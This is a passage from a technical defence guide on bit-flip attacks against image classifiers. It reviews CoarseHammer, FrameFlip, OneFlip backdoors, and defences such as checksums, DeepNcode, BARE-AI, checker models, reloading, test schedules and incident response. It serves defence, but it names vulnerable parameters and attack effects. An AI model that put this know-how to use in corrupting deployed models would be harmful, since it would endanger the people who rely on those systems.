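| ImageNet network | Cap | Accuracy without a flip | Vulnerable parameters |
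|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 56.52% | 47.34% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 39.80% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | highest normal value | 56.52% | 5.32% |
| VGG16 | none | 64.28% | 41.13% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 38.58% | 11.67% |
| VGG16 | highest normal value | 64.28% | 12.14% |

The cap of 6 cut AlexNet's share of vulnerable parameters from 47% to 3%, but it reduced the network's accuracy by 30% in relative terms, three times the relative drop that makes a parameter count as vulnerable. The caps based on normal values gave nearly the same protection without reducing accuracy.

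These caps don't protect the last layer, where a flip can most easily stop the classifier from predicting one class. Even if every feature stays below 6, a last-layer weight of −1.7 × 10^37 produces a hugely negative logit. Limiting the logit to its normal range wouldn't fix this either, because a logit at the bottom of that range is usually still lower than another class's logit.

Hong and colleagues also tested low-precision weights on MNIST. Their introduction gives a fall in vulnerable parameters from 50% to 1–2%, but their table lists 49% for the full-precision LeNet-5, 0% for an 8-bit version and 1% for a binarized version, in which almost every weight is −1 or 1. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.24% at full precision to 99.03% for the 8-bit version and 98.39% for the binarized one. Of the 623 parameters still vulnerable in the binarized network, 420 were in the last layer. As noted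 earlier, the 0% result doesn't rule out the loss of a less common digit.

Few defences specifically address attacks that leave the other classes unaffected. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) mention one in *DeepNcode*, output code matching, which is meant to make such attacks less stealthy. It isn't designed to stop attacks that ruin the whole model.

### CoarseHammer and the arrays that stay at high precision

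CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, uses any flip in the small arrays, such as biases, that quantized models store with more bits per value than their weights. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, one random flip in these arrays lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while a random flip in the 8-bit weights usually had no effect. In simulations, the attack reduced six small and medium-sized networks to chance accuracy in at least 89.8% of runs, using no more than 32 flips. On a real computer, it lowered a ResNet-50's median accuracy from 96.1% to 21.6%.

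The researchers added Ranger, a defence that clips each layer's output at the highest value seen in normal use, but it didn't help. An 8-bit network already clips its outputs to the range 8 bits can hold, and in 91% of the layers Ranger's limits were the same. Flipping a high-order bit of a bias pushes the whole output of one filter to the limit on every image, and clipping doesn't change that. Hong and colleagues' caps worked on full-precision networks because they removed enormous values, but here the damage comes from values within the allowed range.

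CoarseHammer doesn't report accuracy by class and counts a run as a success when overall accuracy falls to chance, so its results aren't evidence that an attacker can remove one chosen class. A 75-point loss on CIFAR-10 must involve most of the ten classes, since each accounts for only about 10 points. In a deep network, nearly all the biases are in earlier layers and affect features that every class uses.

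A last-layer bias is an exception because lowering it can suppress a single class, as calculated earlier. Some of CoarseHammer's random flips may have done this, but confirming it would require results for each class.

Operators should protect the biases as carefully as the weights. This takes little memory because the bias arrays are small. The 1,000 last-layer biases of an ImageNet ResNet-18 take up 4 kilobytes in a 32-bit format. The software could keep three copies of each bias and use the value that appears in at least two of them.

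### Weight checksums

Comparing a checksum of all the weights and biases with a trusted value detects any single bit flip that is present when the program reads them. The full-precision weights of ResNet-18 take up about 45 megabytes. A hash function that processes one gigabyte a second can check them in about 0.05 seconds, so a check every minute uses less than 0.1% of one processor's time.

Some published methods need even less computation and memory. According to Velčický and colleagues, RADAR detects 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18 with less than 1% extra computation and 5.6 kilobytes of memory. HASHTAG detects 100% with 0.01% extra computation and 1.8 kilobytes. Those rates apply to the attacks their developers anticipated. RADAR focuses on the top bits of 8-bit weights, and HASHTAG checks the layers that a gradient search would target. But a gradient search can miss weights that, if changed,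 would make the classifier mislabel a whole class, so checking every array is safer when one class matters.

The monitoring program has to check the copy of the weights that the classifier uses. If that copy is on a graphics card, a checksum of the file or of main memory won't detect a flip in it. The trusted checksum should be stored on another machine, because an attacker who can change the weights may also be able to change a checksum kept beside them.

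A weight checksum also can't detect a change in the program. FrameFlip, a 2024 attack described by Abumandour and colleagues, flips bits in the linear-algebra library that carries out the network's calculations. As with GPUBreach, the weights and their checksum stay the same, so reloading the weights doesn't help. Other programs may share the damaged library, including a second copy of the classifier set up to check the first.

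Because of FrameFlip, the operator should also check the library's code in memory and regularly run known images through the live classifier. FrameFlip is designed to reduce accuracy in general, so it doesn't show that flipping a bit in the library can stop the classifier from recognizing one particular class.

### DeepNcode and BARE-AI

DeepNcode, Velčický and colleagues' own method, changes how the computer stores the weights. *BARE-AI* proposes adding monitors to the hardware that runs the network.

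| | DeepNcode | *BARE-AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Stores each weight as a longer code, so that one flip never produces another valid weight | Compares statistics of each layer's output with a profile of the clean model |
| Faults tested | Three published attacks on 4-bit and 8-bit models, including T-BFA | Random, gradient-chosen and sign-bit flips, from one flip to 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 100%, argued from the code and the speed of Rowhammer | 91.3% for one random flip, 97.4% for eight |
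| Overhead | 50–75% more memory for 8-bit weights, 75–125% more for 4-bit weights | Under 3% more energy, under 4% more chip area, about 10% more time per image |

DeepNcode's 12-bit version stores each 8-bit weight as a 12-bit code, and any two valid codes differ in at least three bits. About 80% of the weight changes in the 8-bit attacks involved the top bit, and two weights that differ only in that bit have codes that differ in all 12. T-BFA's one-to-one attack on an unprotected ResNet-20 took 13.8 flips on average, and the researchers calculate that the same weight changes would take 165 flips with the 12-bit code. But they didn't run a new search against the protected model, and an attacker who knew the code could look for useful changes that take only three flips each.

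Velčický and colleagues' tests on unprotected models also raise doubts about the one-flip results from T-BFA. They ran the one-to-one attack 100 times on an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, choosing the classes at random, and it never succeeded with fewer than eight flips. Rakin and colleagues had reported that nine of the 90 class pairs always took exactly one flip. If the two networks had been equally vulnerable, the chance of 100 random draws missing all nine pairs would be about 3 in 100,000. The difference may come from how each group trained or quantized its network. Results for one copy of a design may therefore not apply to another, so an operator has to test the deployed copy.

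DeepNcode's protection also depends on where the decoded weights are kept. For a 4-bit ResNet-20, decoding takes 37% as long as classifying one image, so the researchers suggest decoding only once every 1,000 images. If the decoded weights stay in ordinary memory between decodings, a single bit flip can change one.

The researchers argue that Rowhammer is too slow to beat regular checks, but they seem to have multiplied by the flip rate instead of dividing by it. At their rate of 0.31 flips a second, the 36 flips in their example would take nearly two minutes rather than 11 seconds, which helps their defence. But a single flip in a decoded weight would take only about three seconds on average.

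*BARE-AI*'s monitors record statistics such as the share of zeros and the spread of values in each layer. A small detector, trained on clean and damaged models, then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. It detects 95–98% of flips in exponent bits but only 70–75% of flips in mantissa bits. Since 23 of a weight's 32 bits are mantissa bits, these rates imply that it would detect at most 81% of random flips. The paper reports 91.3% for a single random flip and doesn't explain the difference.

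The researchers measured detection rates in software with a combination of three machine-learning models, but they calculated the hardware overhead for a much smaller neural network. It is unclear how well the smaller network detects bit flips.

False alarms could be a problem too. The false alarm rate was 4.2% in the single-flip test. If that rate applies to each image, a camera that classifies ten images a second would trigger a false alarm every two or three seconds.

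Neither the DeepNcode paper nor the BARE-AI paper tests whether its method would detect the mislabeling of a whole class. DeepNcode should detect a single flip in any encoded weight, whatever the flip does to the labels, but it doesn't cover biases stored in wider formats. A last-layer flip is harder for BARE-AI to detect, because it changes only one logit and leaves the statistics of every earlier layer the same.

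### A second model

An operator can also compare the classifier's labels with those of a second model. The most reliable method is to run two identical copies of the classifier from separate memory, which doubles the computation but means that any clear disagreement is a sign that something has gone wrong.

DeepDyve, an earlier defence, uses a smaller model as the checker and reruns the main model whenever the two disagree. Abumandour and colleagues tested it with a checker half the size of the main model. The false-positive rate was 9% in normal operation. After 20 flips in each model, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, but it couldn't correct the labels because the second run used the same damaged weights.

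An operator can monitor a deployed classifier by running a second model, the checker, on the same images and flagging those on which the two disagree. If a flipped bit made the classifier mislabel stop signs, the two models would disagree on nearly every image that the checker labels "stop". If stop signs were rare, however, these disagreements would barely change the total share of flagged images and would be harder to notice. The operator should therefore count disagreements separately for each label the checker gives.

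### OneFlip and backdoor defences

In their work on OneFlip, Li and colleagues discuss three types of backdoor defence but measure the effect of only one, retraining. After five more passes through the training data, the average attack success rate on images with the trigger was 13.3% on CIFAR-10, 5.2% on GTSRB, 1.4% on CIFAR-100 and 2.2% on ImageNet. On every dataset, though, the most successful combination of flip and trigger still worked on about 99% of images. Retraining also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.07% to 79.63%.

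The other two types are trigger detectors and input filters. Li and colleagues argue that a scan before deployment can't find a flip that happens later. They acknowledge that input filters could hinder OneFlip.

Of the three, only retraining could also hinder a class-wide flip, by making the attacker's list of critical bits out of date. It also makes the defender's list out of date, so the operator has to repeat the offline audit.

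### Restoring the weights

Reloading from a trusted copy restores every weight exactly. For ResNet-18, this means reading about 45 megabytes, and the service may pause briefly unless another machine takes over. Reloading every hour, even when nobody has detected a flip, limits the damage from each flip to an hour but doesn't prevent another flip.

The operator should make the trusted copy when the model passes its audit and keep it on storage that the classifier's machine can't write to.

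*BARE-AI* includes a repair method that doesn't need a clean copy. In a layer that looks damaged, the method finds weights unusually far from the layer's normal average and resets them to that average. After a 15-flip attack on a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. After 100 sign flips in another ResNet-18, it raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack.

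Sign flips are hard to repair by resetting weights that lie far from their layer's average. If that average is about zero, changing 0.5 to −0.5 leaves the weight about as far from it as before. A rule based on that distance will either miss the damaged weight or also reset healthy ones of the same size. Reloading the weights from a stored copy avoids the problem, and most operators can easily store the extra 45 megabytes.

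### A monitoring schedule for 100 classes

Suppose a road-sign classifier has 100 classes and can process 200 images a second. The camera supplies 10 images a second, and 1% of them show stop signs. The operator collects 20 test images for each class, and the clean model labels them all correctly.

The images should vary in lighting and distance, and they shouldn't all be easy to classify. Those with the largest margins are often the last to be mislabeled, so a set of only these images could miss a partial failure. Images with margins close to zero are also unsuitable, because tiny rounding differences might change their labels. With a suitable set, an uncorrupted model should give the same labels every time, so any change is worth investigating.

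The number of images per class determines how small a failure the test can detect. This table gives the chance that a flip changes none of the test labels for its class, assuming the test images are typical of the class.

| Test images per class | Flip mislabels 90% of the class | Flip mislabels 50% | Flip mislabels 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3% | 59% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.0001% | 12% |

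Running all 2,000 images takes ten seconds. If the operator does this every ten minutes and reads the results at the end of each round, a lost class can go unnoticed for up to 10 minutes and 10 seconds. The longest delay occurs if a bit flips just after the classifier has processed the test images for that class. By the time the next round ends, the camera will have supplied about 61 images of stop signs.

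The operator can detect a flip sooner by spreading the same tests out, running one image per class every 30 seconds and using a different image each time. This gets through the whole set in ten minutes with the same total computation. A completely lost class goes unnoticed for at most 30.5 seconds, in which time the classifier receives about three images of stop signs. If the flip mislabels only 90% of the class, there is a 10% chance of missing it in one round and a 1% chance of missing it in two.

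| | All 20 images per class every 10 minutes | One image per class every 30 seconds | Checksum every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one check | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Longest time a lost class goes unnoticed | 10 minutes 10 seconds | 30.5 seconds | 10 minutes, if the cause is a changed weight |
| Identifies the class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detects a one-bit backdoor | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
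| Detects damage to library code | If it changes a test label | If it changes a test label | No |

If both checks run every ten minutes, the checksum detects a changed weight only about ten seconds sooner in the worst case. But it takes so little computation that the operator can run it far more often. Running it every five seconds uses about 1% of one processor's time and detects a changed weight within about five seconds. Running both checks makes sense because the checksum finds changes that the test images miss, and the images can reveal failures unrelated to the weights.

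The test images must go through the same running process as the camera's pictures, because a separate test program would load its own copy of the weights, which may be undamaged. If several machines share the work, each needs its own tests. If a flip appears and a reload removes it between two checks, neither method will detect it.

### What to do when one class fails

If a wrong label could hurt someone, the operator should first move the work to another machine with a verified copy of the model. The operator should leave the affected process in memory and take these steps in order:

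1. Preserve the evidence. Pause the process and copy the weights, the biases and the library code from the memory that the classifier was using. Save the mislabeled images, their logits, the system's memory-error logs and a list of the other programs and users on the machine.
2. Compare the saved weights and biases with the trusted copy, bit by bit. If one bit differs, make the same change in an offline copy and run the test images to confirm that it causes the failure. If nothing differs, check the library code, then the image preparation and the camera.
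3. Reload the model from the trusted copy, preferably on different hardware. If it has to be the same machine, reboot it instead of restarting only the classifier. Replace any damaged library as well.
4. Retest every class. The flip may have harmed classes that nobody had complained about, and there may have been more than one flip. Use the full test set and compare each class's accuracy with its accuracy before the failure.
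5. Examine the hardware. Check whether ECC is on and whether it has logged errors, and run a memory test. A second flip at the same physical location points to a weak cell, so replace that module or card. A single flip can't show whether the cause was an accident or an attack, so also find out who could run programs on the machine, reach its management hardware or change the model file.
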